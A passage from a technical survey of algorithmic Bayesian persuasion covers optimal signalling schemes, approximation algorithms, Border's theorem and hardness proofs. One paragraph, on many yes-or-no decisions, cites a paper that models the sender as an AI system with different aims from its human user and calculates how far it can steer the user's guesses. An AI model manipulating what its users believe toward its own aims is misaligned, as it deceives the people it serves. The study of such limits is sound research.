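The levels for factories A, B and C are 1, 1/4 and 1/10. The sender still has to choose, for the bad state, a distribution over sets of receivers that includes each receiver i with probability at most a_i and maximises the expected value of f. This maximum, as a function of the levels, is the concave closure of f. Babichenko and Barman show that computing or approximating it is equivalent to doing the same for the sender's best value.

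For some objectives the solution needs no algorithm. Arieli and Babichenko show that a sender with a supermodular objective should correlate the positive recommendations as much as possible. It can do this by drawing one number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and recommending adoption to every receiver whose level is at least t. In the bad state, A, B and C all hear "buy" with probability 0.10, A and B alone with probability 0.15, and A alone with probability 0.75. If the manufacturer needed all three, it would succeed with probability 1/3 + (2/3)(0.10) = 0.4. Of the three factories, only the strictest would affect this probability.

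They also solve the case of objectives that are both anonymous and submodular, where the sender wants the number of adopters to vary as little as possible. The sender can lay intervals of lengths a_1, ..., a_n, one per receiver, end to end on a line, draw t uniformly between 0 and 1, and recommend adoption to the receivers whose intervals contain t, t + 1, t + 2 and so on. No interval is longer than 1, so none contains two of these points, and receiver i hears "adopt" with probability a_i. The levels of A, B and C add up to 1.35, so one factory buys with probability 0.65 and two buy with probability 0.35. For the adviser with two fellowship programmes, the levels add up to 1, so a weak student gets exactly one award.

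An anonymous objective can also have a more irregular shape, such as a bonus at 10 adopters and another at 50. Babichenko and Barman cover every case that never decreases. They start from a formula of Arieli and Babichenko's for the largest total probability that a scheme can put on sets of exactly k receivers. With the levels in decreasing order, it is

```
βk = minimum over m = 0, ..., k−1 of  (am+1 + ... + an) / (k − m)
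```

A set of size k contains at least k − m receivers from outside the m most easily persuaded, so each unit of probability on such sets uses up at least k − m units of the outsiders' combined levels. No scheme can therefore exceed the formula, and a construction attains it. For two of the three factories, the formula gives the smaller of 1.35/2 and 0.35/1, which is the 35 per cent found earlier. Babichenko and Barman divide each receiver's level among the possible set sizes and solve a linear program with about n² variables for n receivers, or roughly 400 when n is 20.

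### Submodular objectives

For two states and a general submodular objective, Babichenko and Barman give an efficient algorithm that achieves a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best value, less an arbitrarily small amount. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard, by adapting a hardness proof for auctions in which bidders value bundles of goods.

Their algorithm first sets aside the receivers with levels below 1/n², whom it persuades only one at a time. It then restricts the scheme to a uniform choice among N = n⁴(n + 1) sets, with repeats allowed, so that receiver i can belong to at most a_i N of them. Filling the sets is then a standard problem of maximising a submodular function under limits on how often each element appears, which the continuous greedy algorithm solves to within a factor of 1 − 1/e. Continuous greedy raises the inclusion probabilities gradually, at each moment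 in the direction that adds most. The rate of gain is always at least the remaining gap to the optimum, so after one unit of time the gap is at most 1/e of its starting value.

The efficiency refers to how N grows with the number of receivers. With 20 receivers, N is 3.36 million, more than the 1.05 million possible sets of receivers. The number of sets first exceeds N at 23 receivers.

The 63 per cent is also a worst case, and some priors give a better guarantee. The sender always earns the full payoff f(everyone) in the good state, so the approximation loses payoff only in the bad state. If the objective is the same in both states and the good state has probability 1/3, the guarantee for the total is at least 1/3 + (2/3)(0.632), or about 75 per cent. Accordingly, the step that extends the hardness result to persuasion uses priors under which the good state is very unlikely.

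Dughmi and Xu extend the guarantee to many listed states, with an additional loss ε that can be made arbitrarily small, though a smaller ε means a longer running time. The persuasion levels don't help here, because a receiver with several bad states has one budget to divide among them, and the best division depends on the objective. Dughmi and Xu prove that some nearly optimal scheme picks uniformly from a list of K sets in each state, where K = 108 n log(2n|Θ|)/ε³ and |Θ| is the number of states.

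The proof starts from a best scheme and modifies it. It removes every recommendation against a receiver's interest that has probability below ε/(3n), which lowers the sender's utility by at most ε/3. It then scales the other recommendations against receivers' interests down by a factor 3/(3 + ε), which lowers the utility by at most another ε/3 and leaves some slack in the obedience conditions. Finally, it draws K sets at random from the modified scheme in each state. With positive probability, the sample lowers the sender's utility by at most a further ε/3 and its random errors stay within the slack, so a sample with both properties exists. To find a good one, the algorithm runs continuous greedy on the K lists of inclusion probabilities. The resulting scheme picks one list at random and includes each receiver independently with the listed probability.

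For 20 receivers, three states and ε = 0.1, K is about ten million. As with two states, the result is useful when there are so many receivers that 2^n is too large to compute with but a polynomial in n is not. With two states, an even simpler scheme that signals to each receiver separately and ignores the objective achieves the fraction 1 − 1/e.

Castiglioni and colleagues point out that the more direct route, using an approximate maximisation in the ellipsoid method, has no guarantee in general, because an oracle that misses some violated constraints can lead the method to a wrong answer. They avoid this problem with an analysis specific to this program and its dual, which also gives them an approximation algorithm for the one-off problem with known types.

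### Choosing the correlation

These algorithms rely on binary actions, so that a scheme can be written as a distribution over sets. Arieli and colleagues prove that in a given state only each receiver's own distribution of beliefs is constrained, which allows a more general formulation. The sender first chooses a distribution of beliefs for each receiver, as if that receiver were alone. Then, separately in each state, it chooses how to correlate these distributions. In the adoption model, the sender first chooses the probabilities x_i(θ) subject to obedience, and the best correlation then gives the concave closure of f_θ at those probabilities. The sender's problem with many states is therefore to maximise a weighted sum of concave closures, one per state, under n linear constraints.

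The second stage is an optimal transport problem. In the original version of this problem, a planner knows how much ore each mine produces and how much each town consumes, and chooses how much to ship along each route to minimize the total cost. In persuasion, one receiver's possible beliefs replace the mines and another's replace the towns. The plan specifies how often each pair of beliefs occurs together, and the cost is the negative of the sender's payoff.

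This formulation handles receivers whose actions vary continuously with their beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and two workers put in effort in proportion to their confidence that it is good. When the project is bad, the manager wants the more confident worker to be as confident as possible. The best scheme encourages both workers if the project is good and one, chosen at random, if it is bad. At least one worker is therefore always encouraged, and an encouraged worker assigns probability 2/3 to the project being good.

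No scheme does better. In the bad state, each worker's odds that the project is good average at most 1, their prior value. The higher of the two workers' odds is at most their sum, so it averages at most 2. Odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 2/3, and probability is a concave function of odds, so the more confident worker's probability averages at most 2/3 in the bad state.

For supermodular objectives, the transport problem has a known solution, which matches high values with high values. Arieli and colleagues use it to show that if the receivers are also interchangeable, the sender can do as well with public messages as with private ones, and needs no more messages than there are states, for any finite number of receivers and states.

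The transport formulation also has a dual, but instead of a single price for each receiver it has functions defined over all the beliefs a receiver might hold. No general algorithm computes these functions, and Arieli and colleagues use them to check whether a guessed policy is optimal. Suppose an object is worth 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and an antiques dealer knows which. The dealer buys it from the owner at the owner's expected value and sells it at the buyer's. The natural guess is to tell one side the truth and the other nothing, which earns p(1 − p) on average. Arieli and colleagues give dual functions that prove no policy earns more. The example assumes that the owner and buyer infer nothing from the dealer's willingness to trade.

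### Receivers who disagree

The results so far assume a common prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a sender and a single receiver who openly disagree about the probabilities of the states but agree on how the sender's experiment works. It shows that the sender's expected payoff under its own prior equals that of a sender who shares the receiver's prior and whose payoff in each state is multiplied by the ratio of the sender's prior probability of that state to the receiver's.

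With several receivers who hold different priors, rescaling the sender's payoff cannot match all of them at once, but the same step works on the receivers' side. If receiver i has prior μ_i and the sender has prior μ, the obedience condition is

```
Σθ μi(θ) xi(θ) ui(θ) ≥ 0,   or equally

Σθ μ(θ) xi(θ) ũi(θ) ≥ 0,    where ũi(θ) = ui(θ) · μi(θ)/μ(θ)
```

This is the condition for a receiver who shares the sender's prior and has payoffs ũ_i. The sender's objective does not change, so the equivalence theorem and the results for each kind of objective apply unchanged.

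Suppose all three factories gain 1 from a good machine and lose 1 from a bad one, but factory A thinks the machine is good with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/5 and C with probability 1/11. The manufacturer still thinks it is good with probability 1/3. For B, the likelihood ratios are 3/5 in the good state and 6/5 in the bad one, so B's rescaled loss is twice its rescaled gain, as in the earlier example, where B lost 2 from a bad machine. The ratios for A and C also reproduce their earlier stakes. The program and the best scheme are therefore the same as before, as are the prices up to scale, and the manufacturer still expects to succeed with probability 0.567. Factory C, which thinks a bad machine is more likely than the manufacturer does, would put that probability at 0.409.

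Disagreement about the prior changes what persuasion can achieve. In Alonso and Câmara's main example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit they expect. With a common prior, no experiment can raise average effort, because beliefs average out to the prior. Suppose instead that the politician assigns the three values probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat assigns them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Without information, the bureaucrat's effort is 1.7. A test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5 lowers effort to 1.5 if it is and raises effort to 1.83 if it isn't. The politician thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the benefit isn't 1.5, and so expects an average effort of 1.8.

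The rescaling requires the sender to know the priors, and Alonso and Câmara assume that every state has positive probability for both sides. Under these conditions it also covers some mistaken beliefs. In *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025), the state has two parts, and a naive receiver knows how likely each value of each part is but ignores the dependence between them. If each part is good half the time and the two agree 90 per cent of the time, this receiver assigns probability 1/4 to every combination. The sender can treat the receiver as having the correct prior after multiplying the receiver's payoffs by 5/9 where the parts agree and by 5 where they differ.

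### When the list has m^n entries

Every step of these algorithms, including rescaling, goes through the states one by one. If the state is a joint outcome with n parts that each take m values, finding the best set for any one state is no harder than before, but the dual has m^n variables y_θ and each round of the ellipsoid method needs m^n maximisations. With 20 three-valued parts, that is about 3.5 billion per round.

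Working with B(α) directly avoids the y_θ and leaves only n prices to find, but the average over states in the definition of B(α) still has m^n terms. A product prior alone does not shorten this average, because the best set in each state can depend on all parts of the state at once. The average reduces to n sums of m terms when the problem splits by receiver, as it did for the manufacturer that counts sales.

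In any state where one set is strictly best at the right prices, an optimal scheme must recommend that set, and a sender who knows the prices can find it with a single maximisation. Where several sets tie, the prices don't determine which to recommend. When the machine is bad, for example, four sets tie at the prices found above: A and B, A and C, A alone, and no factory. The manufacturer has to recommend the two pairs with probabilities 0.25 and 0.10. These probabilities come from the obedience conditions, which sum over every state.

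## Exact algorithms that survive on a joint outcome

An obedience condition sums terms over every state, but often only the totals matter. For example, the manufacturer that counts its sales needs just two averages for each factory. Auction theorists call such a short list of averages a reduced form. It determines every payoff and obedience condition and leaves out the rest of the scheme. A sender who can optimise over the reduced form never has to write down the m^n states.

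Some short lists, however, do not correspond to any scheme. In the manufacturer's case, any two numbers between 0 and 1 give a valid scheme, but when one message has to serve several parts of the state, the averages restrict each other. Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden (2018), in *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem*, give an example with two fair coins and an event E of probability 1/2. E can have probability 0.7 when the first coin lands heads and also 0.7 when the second does, but it can't have probability 0.8 in both cases. At 0.8, E and heads on the first coin would occur together with probability 0.4, as would E and heads on the second. Both coins land heads only a quarter of the time, so these two events overlap by at most 0.25, and E would need a probability of at least 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.55. The same limit applies to the sender if the coins are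 two parts of a state and E is a public "buy" message.

An exact algorithm for a joint outcome therefore needs a reduced form and a fast test of whether some scheme can produce it.

### One receiver and n similar actions

In their paper on one receiver, Dughmi and Xu find both for a receiver who chooses among n actions with independent and identically distributed payoffs. Each action has one of m types. An action has type j with probability q_j, and choosing it then pays the sender ξ_j and the receiver ρ_j.

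Their example is the adviser's problem with two stocks in place of the graduating students. Each stock is equally likely to have a low, medium or high short-term return, worth 0, 1 + ε or 2 to an investor who will buy one of the two and cares only about that return. Only medium stocks do well in the long run, so the investor's financial adviser gets 1 if the investor buys a medium stock and 0 otherwise.

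There are nine equally likely states. If the adviser reveals everything, the investor buys a high stock whenever there is one and a medium stock in only three states, so the adviser gets 1/3. Revealing nothing also gives 1/3. The best scheme, as with the students, is to recommend a medium stock if there is one and otherwise a stock at random. The investor then buys a medium stock in all five states that contain one, so the adviser gets 5/9.

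To find such a scheme without listing states, Dughmi and Xu first record the probability that the scheme recommends action i while action k has type j, for every i, k and j. These probabilities determine the sender's payoff and how the recommended action compares with each alternative. With 20 actions and three types, there are 1,200 probabilities, compared with about 70 billion variables in the original program.

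Symmetry shortens the list further. The actions are independent and identically distributed, so, as with the identical factories, the sender can shuffle their labels at random without losing payoff or obedience, provided it undoes the shuffle on the recommendation. After the shuffle, it no longer matters which action the scheme recommends or which alternative the receiver considers. Two vectors remain:

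```
xj = probability that the scheme recommends a given action
     and that action has type j
yj = probability that the scheme recommends a given action
     and a given other action has type j
```

The 1,200 numbers have become six. The scheme recommends each action with probability 1/n, so the entries of x add up to 1/n. The scheme always recommends either a given action or one of the n − 1 others, so x_j + (n − 1)y_j = q_j. The sender's problem is now

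```
maximise    n Σj ξj xj
subject to  Σj ρj xj ≥ Σj ρj yj
            xj + (n − 1) yj = qj       for every type j
            Σj xj = 1/n
            some scheme produces x and y
```

For the two stocks, with types in the order low, medium, high, the best scheme has x = (2, 5, 2)/18 and y = (4, 1, 4)/18. In the program's obedience constraint, the recommended stock has value (9 + 5ε)/18 and the other has value (9 + ε)/18, so the investor obeys. The adviser's payoff is 2 × 5/18 = 5/9.

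Without its last line, the program's optimum would be x = (1.5, 6, 1.5)/18, which satisfies the other constraints and gives the adviser 2/3. No scheme can achieve that, because a medium stock exists in only 5/9 of cases.

### Border's theorem

To test the last line, Dughmi and Xu turn the problem into an auction. Each action is a bidder, and recommending an action means awarding a single item to that bidder. A bidder of type j wins with probability τ_j = x_j/q_j, so a medium stock wins with probability 5/6, and a low or high stock with probability 1/3. Dughmi and Xu prove that a scheme can produce x and y exactly when the two balance equations hold and some auction can produce these winning probabilities.

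Economists had already worked out which winning probabilities are possible. As Gopalan and colleagues recount, Maskin and Riley drew attention to the question, Matthews conjectured the answer, and Kim Border proved it in 1991. Suppose a set of types is marked for each bidder. The item can go to a bidder with a marked type only if there is one, so the probability that the winner has a marked type cannot exceed the probability that at least one bidder does. Border's theorem says that if a table of winning probabilities meets this requirement for every choice of marked types, some rule for awarding the item produces it.

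When the bidders are identical, it is enough to mark the same set S for all of them, and the condition becomes

```
n Σ(j in S) xj ≤ 1 − (1 − Σ(j in S) qj)^n      for every set S of types
```

For two stocks and S = {medium}, the right-hand side is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, which is the adviser's best payoff. For 20 students it is 1 − (2/3)^20, the 99.97 per cent from the earlier example.

Three types have only seven non-empty sets, so the sender can write out every inequality. With 50 types there are more than a quadrillion sets, but only 50 need checking. Replacing part of S with equally likely types that win more often raises the left-hand side without changing the right-hand side, so the inequalities hardest to satisfy are those for the type with the highest winning probability, the top two types, and so on. Sorting the types and checking these sets gives a separation oracle, with which the ellipsoid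 method solves the sender's problem in time polynomial in n and m. *Reduced Forms* (2026) replaces Border's constraints with a one-dimensional test along a curve for a broader class of auctions.

The achievable tables always form a polytope, so a list of linear inequalities describes them in any problem of this kind. Border's list is useful because a computer can quickly recognise and check each inequality on it. Gopalan and colleagues define a "generalized Border's theorem" by this property and note that exact versions exist only for modest extensions, such as auctions of several identical units to bidders who each want one.

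### Three stocks

The two balance equations also simplify obedience. Substituting for y turns the first constraint into n Σ ρ_j x_j ≥ Σ ρ_j q_j, which means the recommended action must be worth at least as much on average as one picked blindly.

Suppose there are three stocks and a medium return is worth 0.2. A stock picked blindly is worth 2.2/3 on average, or about 0.733. The adviser would like to recommend a medium stock whenever there is one, which happens in 19 of the 27 states, and a high stock in the seven states that have a high one but no medium one. The recommended stock would be worth (19 × 0.2 + 7 × 2)/27 on average, or about 0.659. That is less than a blind pick, so the investor would ignore the advice.

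Let M and H be the probabilities that the recommended stock is medium and high. Obedience requires 0.2M + 2H ≥ 2.2/3, and Border's inequality for the set {medium, high} requires M + H ≤ 26/27. Together they imply that M is at most 161/243, or about 0.663. The adviser reaches this limit by recommending a low stock only if all three are low, and by recommending a high stock instead of a medium one in about 9 per cent of the states that contain both. The adviser's payoff is then 0.663, compared with 0.333 from saying nothing and 0.259 from revealing everything. Without the obedience constraint, it would be 0.704, the probability that at least one stock is medium.

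### Running the scheme, and where the match with auctions ends

Solving the program gives a pair of vectors, but the sender needs a recommendation for the actual state. An existing algorithm can run an auction with any achievable winning probabilities, one set of bidders at a time. Dughmi and Xu give this algorithm the types of the actions, shuffle the labels at random, and recommend the winner.

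The shuffle matters because a receiver's incentives depend on more than a bidder's do. A bidder deciding whether to lie about their type considers only their own chance of winning and what they pay, but a receiver deciding whether to disobey compares the recommended action with the others, so the losers' types when a particular action wins also matter. If the actions are identical and the scheme treats them alike, the equation x_j + (n − 1)y_j = q_j gives this information. If the actions have different distributions, the winning probabilities do not determine it, and the method fails, as Dughmi and Xu prove.

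Independent, identical actions are not enough on their own either. Dughmi and Xu show that maximising an arbitrary linear function of the longer list (1,200 entries in the example) is intractable even with two types. Their algorithm can use the short list because the sender's objective also treats all the actions alike.

### Counting instead of listing

If the order of the parts does not matter, the sender can also replace the state with a count, as the manufacturer did with the number of bad parts. Twenty stocks of three types (low, medium and high) have 3.5 billion possible states but only 231 possible combinations of counts. For each combination, the sender needs only the probabilities of recommending a low, a medium or a high stock, which makes 693 variables. This method needs no auction theory, and the prior can be correlated as long as reordering the stocks does not change the probability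 of a state. However, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of types, so Border's theorem is the better tool when there are many types.

*Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses counts when the state is a database. The database records a yes-or-no trait for each of n people, such as whether they belong to the group an advertiser wants to reach. A platform wants to persuade the advertiser to buy space without revealing too much about any one person. Differential privacy formalizes this limit by requiring that changing one person's entry change the probability of any signal by at most a factor of e^ε. A looser version also allows a small additional difference δ.

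For a database with a single person, this means no signal can change the odds by more than a factor of e^ε. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so a receiver whose odds need to rise by more than this cannot be persuaded. In one of the paper's examples, the sender gets 0.95 without a privacy requirement and 0 with ε = 0.1.

With 20 people there are 1,048,576 possible databases and more than ten million pairs that differ in a single entry, and the privacy condition applies to each pair. Pan and colleagues assume that databases with the same number of yes entries are equally likely and that payoffs depend only on that number. The sender can then average any scheme over all reorderings of the people. Because the privacy conditions are linear, the averaged scheme still satisfies them, and it also preserves obedience and the sender's payoff. This reduces the problem to 21 counts and 20 pairs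 of neighbouring counts.

There can still be too many signals if there are many receivers. Pan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the sender cares only about how many receivers act. This makes the objective anonymous, so the separation oracle for anonymous objectives in the shared-state model works here too.

Counts are not enough if the advertiser values some people more than others, or if each person has a different prior probability, because two databases with the same count are then not interchangeable. Counts still work if people fall into a few groups whose members are interchangeable. For example, when only some entries need protection, Pan and colleagues keep one count for those entries and one for the rest.

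### Many yes-or-no decisions

Independence can make the problem tractable without any symmetry if the receiver's decisions are separate. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, consider a state made of n bits and a receiver who guesses each bit and earns one point per correct guess. The sender wants the receiver to guess 1 as often as possible. The paper's sender is an AI system that knows more than its human user and has different aims, but the mathematics applies to any informed sender. The receiver can also be treated as n receivers who each make one decision after seeing the same public message.

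Let p_i be the prior probability that bit i is 1. If p_i is at least 1/2, the receiver may guess 1 every time. Otherwise, the prosecutor's argument limits the probability of guessing 1 to 2p_i. No scheme can therefore give the sender more than

```
M = Σi min(1, 2pi)
```

Yachbes and Tardos prove that the sender's best payoff equals M whenever the bits are independent. The sender runs the prosecutor's scheme separately on each bit with p_i below 1/2, recommending 1 with probability p_i/(1 − p_i) when the bit is 0. The receiver sees all n recommendations, which does no harm because the bits are independent. The manufacturer that counts sales could likewise publish its recommendations. Computing the scheme takes n divisions, although there are 2^n states and 2^n possible sets of recommendations.

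Correlation can put M out of reach. The paper gives a prior over six bits that has only six possible states:

| State | Probability |
|---|---|
| 010111 | 0.3 |
| 001000 | 0.2 |
| 111000 | 0.2 |
| 100110 | 0.1 |
| 100011 | 0.1 |
| 100101 | 0.1 |

The third bit is 1 with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.5, so M is 5.8. To reach it, the sender would have to recommend 1 for the third bit exactly 80 per cent of the time, including every case in which that bit is 1. In the remaining 20 per cent, the receiver would learn that the third bit is 0. In every state where the third bit is 0, at least two of the last three bits are 1, so the receiver would then think at least one particular bit among those three more than 50 per cent likely to be 1. Since that bit's probability must average 0.5 across messages, it would fall below 0.5 after some other message, and the receiver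 would then guess 0, which puts the sender's payoff below 5.8. The best payoff is 5, which Yachbes and Tardos confirm with a scheme that attains it and a dual solution that rules out anything higher.

Any loss to the sender benefits the receiver here. The expected number of correct guesses plus the expected number of 1s guessed is at most n plus the expected number of 1s in the state. When the bits are independent, the receiver scores the same under the sender's best scheme as by guessing from the prior alone. With the six-bit prior, the receiver's score rises from 3.1 to 3.9 out of six.

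Two results limit the loss from correlation. If every state is at least 1 − η times as likely as it would be with independent bits, the sender can still get at least (1 − η)M. For any prior, the sender can also draw a second state from the prior and announce both states without saying which is real. The receiver considers them equally likely and guesses 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. Yachbes and Tardos show that this gives the sender at least the average of M and the expected number of 1s in the state, which is at least three quarters of M. For the six-bit prior, it gives 4.39. The scheme depends on the receiver being willing to guess 1 at even odds. A receiver who needed to be 60 per cent sure would not guess 1 on any bit where the two announced states differ.

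### Receivers who compete

When receivers affect one another, there can be as many joint actions as joint states. *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (Zhou, Nguyen and Xu, 2021) studies games in which each receiver picks one of R resources and the cost of a resource rises with the number of receivers who use it. The sender knows the state, which determines the costs, and wants to minimise the total cost.

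In one example, two drivers choose among three roads. A coin toss decides which of the first two is good and which is bad. The good road is free for a single driver and costs each driver 1 if both use it, and the bad road costs 2. The third road is safe and always costs slightly less than 1.2. If both drivers know which road is good, both take it, for a total cost of 2. If neither knows, they take different uncertain roads, and the total is again 2. The best public message makes both drivers 80 per cent sure which road is good. One takes that road and the other takes the safe one, for a total of just under 1.6. The best private scheme tells only one driver which road is good. That driver takes it, the other takes the safe road, and the total falls to just under 1.2.

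With 20 drivers and three roads there are 3.5 billion joint actions, but again only 231 possible combinations of loads (the number of drivers on each road). A driver's cost depends on these loads, both on the current road and after switching to another. The reduced form therefore gives, for each state, the probability that the loads take given values while driver i takes road r, which makes 13,860 numbers per state.

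A table is possible exactly when it meets three conditions, all easy to check. Each driver's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state, with zeros for roads closed to that driver. The probability of each set of loads must be the same whichever driver's entries are used to compute it. Given the loads, the drivers' probabilities of taking road r must add up to the load on r. Zhou and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient by showing how to produce the recommendations. The sender first draws the loads, then treats the drivers' probabilities given those loads as a flow from drivers to roads. Because the loads are whole numbers, the flow is a mixture of assignments that each put every driver on one road, and the sender draws one of them. For instance, if two of three drivers must take the first road and each is equally likely to be among them, the sender picks at random which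 driver takes the other road.

Zhou and colleagues point out how this differs from an auction. A bidder's incentives depend only on that bidder's own chances, whereas a driver's also depend on beliefs about what the other drivers will do, and the reduced form has to include those beliefs.

Public messages need a different method because they give all drivers the same belief, and that belief may allow several equilibria. Zhou and colleagues assume that the drivers play the one with the lowest total travel time. Their algorithm groups beliefs by the number of drivers on each road and by whether a driver on each road would gain by moving to each of the others. Three roads require six such comparisons, which have 64 possible patterns of results. Twenty drivers can split across three roads in 231 ways, so the algorithm solves at most 14,784 small linear programs in each round of a larger search.

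Both algorithms run in polynomial time only when the number of roads is fixed. As the number of roads grows, the number of possible loads grows too, and finding near-optimal public messages becomes NP-hard. The algorithms also go through the states one by one. That is acceptable if the joint outcome has one part per road, because three roads with three possible conditions each make only 27 states. If the state had one part per driver, there would again be m^n states.

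### Receivers of a few types

Shaki and colleagues limit the number of receiver types instead of limiting resources. Receivers of the same type have the same payoffs, and everyone else's payoff depends only on how many receivers of each type take each action. In one example, a drug company wants a committee of two senior and three junior members to approve a drug. The five yes-or-no votes can combine in 32 ways, but there are only 12 possible pairs of counts, with zero to two senior approvals and zero to three junior ones.

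With a public signal, the sender needs to consider only one vector of votes for each count. All the members hold the same belief, so members of the same type are interchangeable. If the sender always asks the same senior member to cast the only senior vote for approval, that member has the same reasons to comply as the other senior member would have had.

This fails with private signals, and the fellowship example from the beginning shows why. The adviser tosses a coin to decide which programme gets a weak student's only favourable letter. If a representative vector stood in for "one favourable letter", that letter would always go to the same programme, which would then get a favourable letter for every student, excellent or weak, and learn nothing from it. Under that restriction, the adviser's chance of securing an award falls from 1 to 2/3, because the other programme would get a favourable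 letter only when the first one did.

Shaki and colleagues reintroduce randomization through a lottery policy, in which the sender chooses a representative vector and then shuffles the roles at random among receivers of the same type. They prove that some lottery policy is always optimal, so the program needs variables only for the representative vectors.

They also let groups of receivers disobey together, and then recommendations alone may not be enough. Suppose the sender wants two receivers to take an action that gives each a modest payoff. They could instead switch together to a pair of actions that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. There are two equally likely states, and the state determines who gets the 10. If the receivers learn nothing about the state, each expects 5 from switching, and both switch. If the sender reveals the state, the one who would get 0 refuses, and the joint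 deviation fails. The sender therefore has to add information to the recommendation that gives some receiver a reason to block each possible joint deviation.

The number of such explanations stays polynomial if the number of types, the number of actions, and the size of the largest group that can deviate are all fixed. If the group size can grow with the problem, finding the best scheme is NP-hard for both public and private signals. As in the congestion games, the list of states has to be short. If each committee member had a separate part of the state, the list would again have m^n entries, unless the parts were interchangeable too.

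## Hardness proofs: what cannot be computed, and under which assumptions

The exact algorithms for joint outcomes all relied on some regularity, such as interchangeable actions, separate decisions or a small number of roads. Complexity theorists use reductions to show that a problem is intractable without such regularity. A reduction converts each instance of a problem already believed to be intractable into an instance of the new problem whose answer settles the old one. If the conversion is quick, a fast algorithm for the new problem would also solve the old one quickly. A problem is NP-hard if every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check reduces to it in this way. It is #P-hard (read "sharp-P-hard") if every problem of counting such solutions reduces to it. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero means that one does.

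### Counting equal splits

The hardness proof for joint outcomes starts from a list of positive whole numbers a_1, ..., a_n. Give each number a plus or minus sign by tossing a fair coin, and add them up. The average absolute value of the total is the Khintchine constant of the list:

```
K(a) = E |θ1 a1 + ... + θn an|      each θi is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2
```

For the list 1, 2, 3, the eight sign patterns give totals of ±6, ±4, ±2 and 0 (twice). Their absolute values sum to 24, so K = 24/8 = 3.

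Adding a 1 to the end of the list raises this average, K, by exactly the probability that the original total is 0. A non-zero total x becomes x + 1 or x − 1, whose absolute values average |x|, so its contribution stays the same. A total of 0 becomes ±1 and contributes 1 instead of 0. For example, adding a 1 to the list 1, 2, 3 raises K from 3 to 3.25, because 1 and 2 balance 3 in two of the eight sign patterns. Computing K exactly for both lists is therefore enough to count the ways to split the original list into two groups with equal totals, which is a standard #P-hard problem.

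Gopalan and colleagues connect this constant to a town deciding whether to build a bridge. Resident i values the bridge at either 0 or a_i, with equal probability, and only the resident knows which. By auction theory, the rule that raises the most money is to add a_i for each resident who wants the bridge, subtract a_i for each who doesn't, and build if the total is positive. The expected revenue is K(a)/2, which is 1.5 for three residents with values 1, 2 and 3. Applying the rule to n residents takes only n additions, but computing its expected revenue is #P-hard in general.

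This limits how far Border's theorem, the list of inequalities behind the exact algorithm for identical actions, can extend. Suppose a similar list described the achievable averages for the bridge, and every inequality in it was quick to recognise and check. One violated inequality would then prove that a table of averages is unachievable, so testing a table would be no harder than answering an NP question. The ellipsoid method could compute the optimal revenue from polynomially many such tests, so NP questions would be enough to compute a #P-hard quantity. By Toda's theorem, this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes built on NP that complexity theorists expect to have infinitely many distinct levels.

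Gopalan and colleagues prove the same barrier for auctions of several different items where each bidder wants one item, and for those where each bidder wants a particular pair. Their argument also rules out other exact shortcuts, such as a polynomial-size linear program with extra variables. It does not rule out approximate versions of Border's theorem, which exist for a wide range of auctions.

### From the count to a persuasion problem

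In their paper on one receiver, Dughmi and Xu extend this hardness to a receiver who chooses among independent actions with different payoffs. They start with a state of n fair coins and a scheme that sends one of two signals, + or −, each half the time. Let x_i be the probability that the scheme sends + and coin i lands heads, and call a list x achievable if some such scheme produces it. The largest value of Σ a_i(4x_i − 1) over achievable lists is K(a), which the sender reaches by sending + whenever the signed total is positive. Maximising a linear function over the set of achievable lists is therefore #P-hard. A fast test for membership in such a set would give a fast way to optimise over it, so deciding whether a given list is achievable is also #P-hard.

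The two coins from the previous section are a small example. If + is the event E, the probabilities of 0.7 correspond to x = (0.35, 0.35), which is achievable, and the probabilities of 0.8 correspond to x = (0.4, 0.4), which is not.

The next step is to build a persuasion problem whose answer reveals whether x is achievable. The receiver has n regular actions and one special action. The special action always pays the receiver 0 and the sender a tiny amount ε. Regular action i pays the receiver α_i if coin i lands heads and β_i if it lands tails, and costs the sender the same amount, where

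```
αi = (1 − 2xi) / (1 − 4xi)        βi = −2xi / (1 − 4xi)
```

For x_i = 0.4, the payoffs are −1/3 and 4/3, and for x_i = 0.35 they are −3/4 and 7/4. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so each regular action is worth 1/2 to the receiver before any signal. If some scheme achieves the list x, each regular action is worth exactly 0 after that scheme sends +. A coin with x_i = 1/4 makes no difference to the test, so the proof drops it.

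The sender loses whatever the receiver gains from a regular action. The sender therefore has no reason to help the receiver tell regular actions apart, and needs only two messages, "take the special action" and "take a regular one". The receiver obeys the special message only if every regular action is then worth at most 0 to them. Since each regular action is worth 1/2 to the receiver on average, the other message must contribute at least 1/2 to the receiver's expected payoff and at most −1/2 to the sender's. If the special message has probability p, the sender gets at most −1/2 + εp.

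Dughmi and Xu make ε so small that the sender never gives up any part of the −1/2 to increase p. The sender then chooses the largest p that keeps every regular action worth exactly 0 after the special message. If x is achievable, p can reach 1/2. Conversely, if p can reach 1/2 or more, the sender can randomly withhold some of the special messages to lower p to 1/2, which gives a scheme with the list x. The sender's best payoff is therefore at least −1/2 + ε/2 if and only if x is achievable.

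With two coins and x_i = 0.35, the sender recommends the special action whenever both coins land heads and in three quarters of the cases with exactly one head, so p = 0.625. With x_i = 0.4, the payoffs allow this recommendation in only a third of the cases with exactly one head, so p is 0.417, below 1/2.

### What the theorem covers

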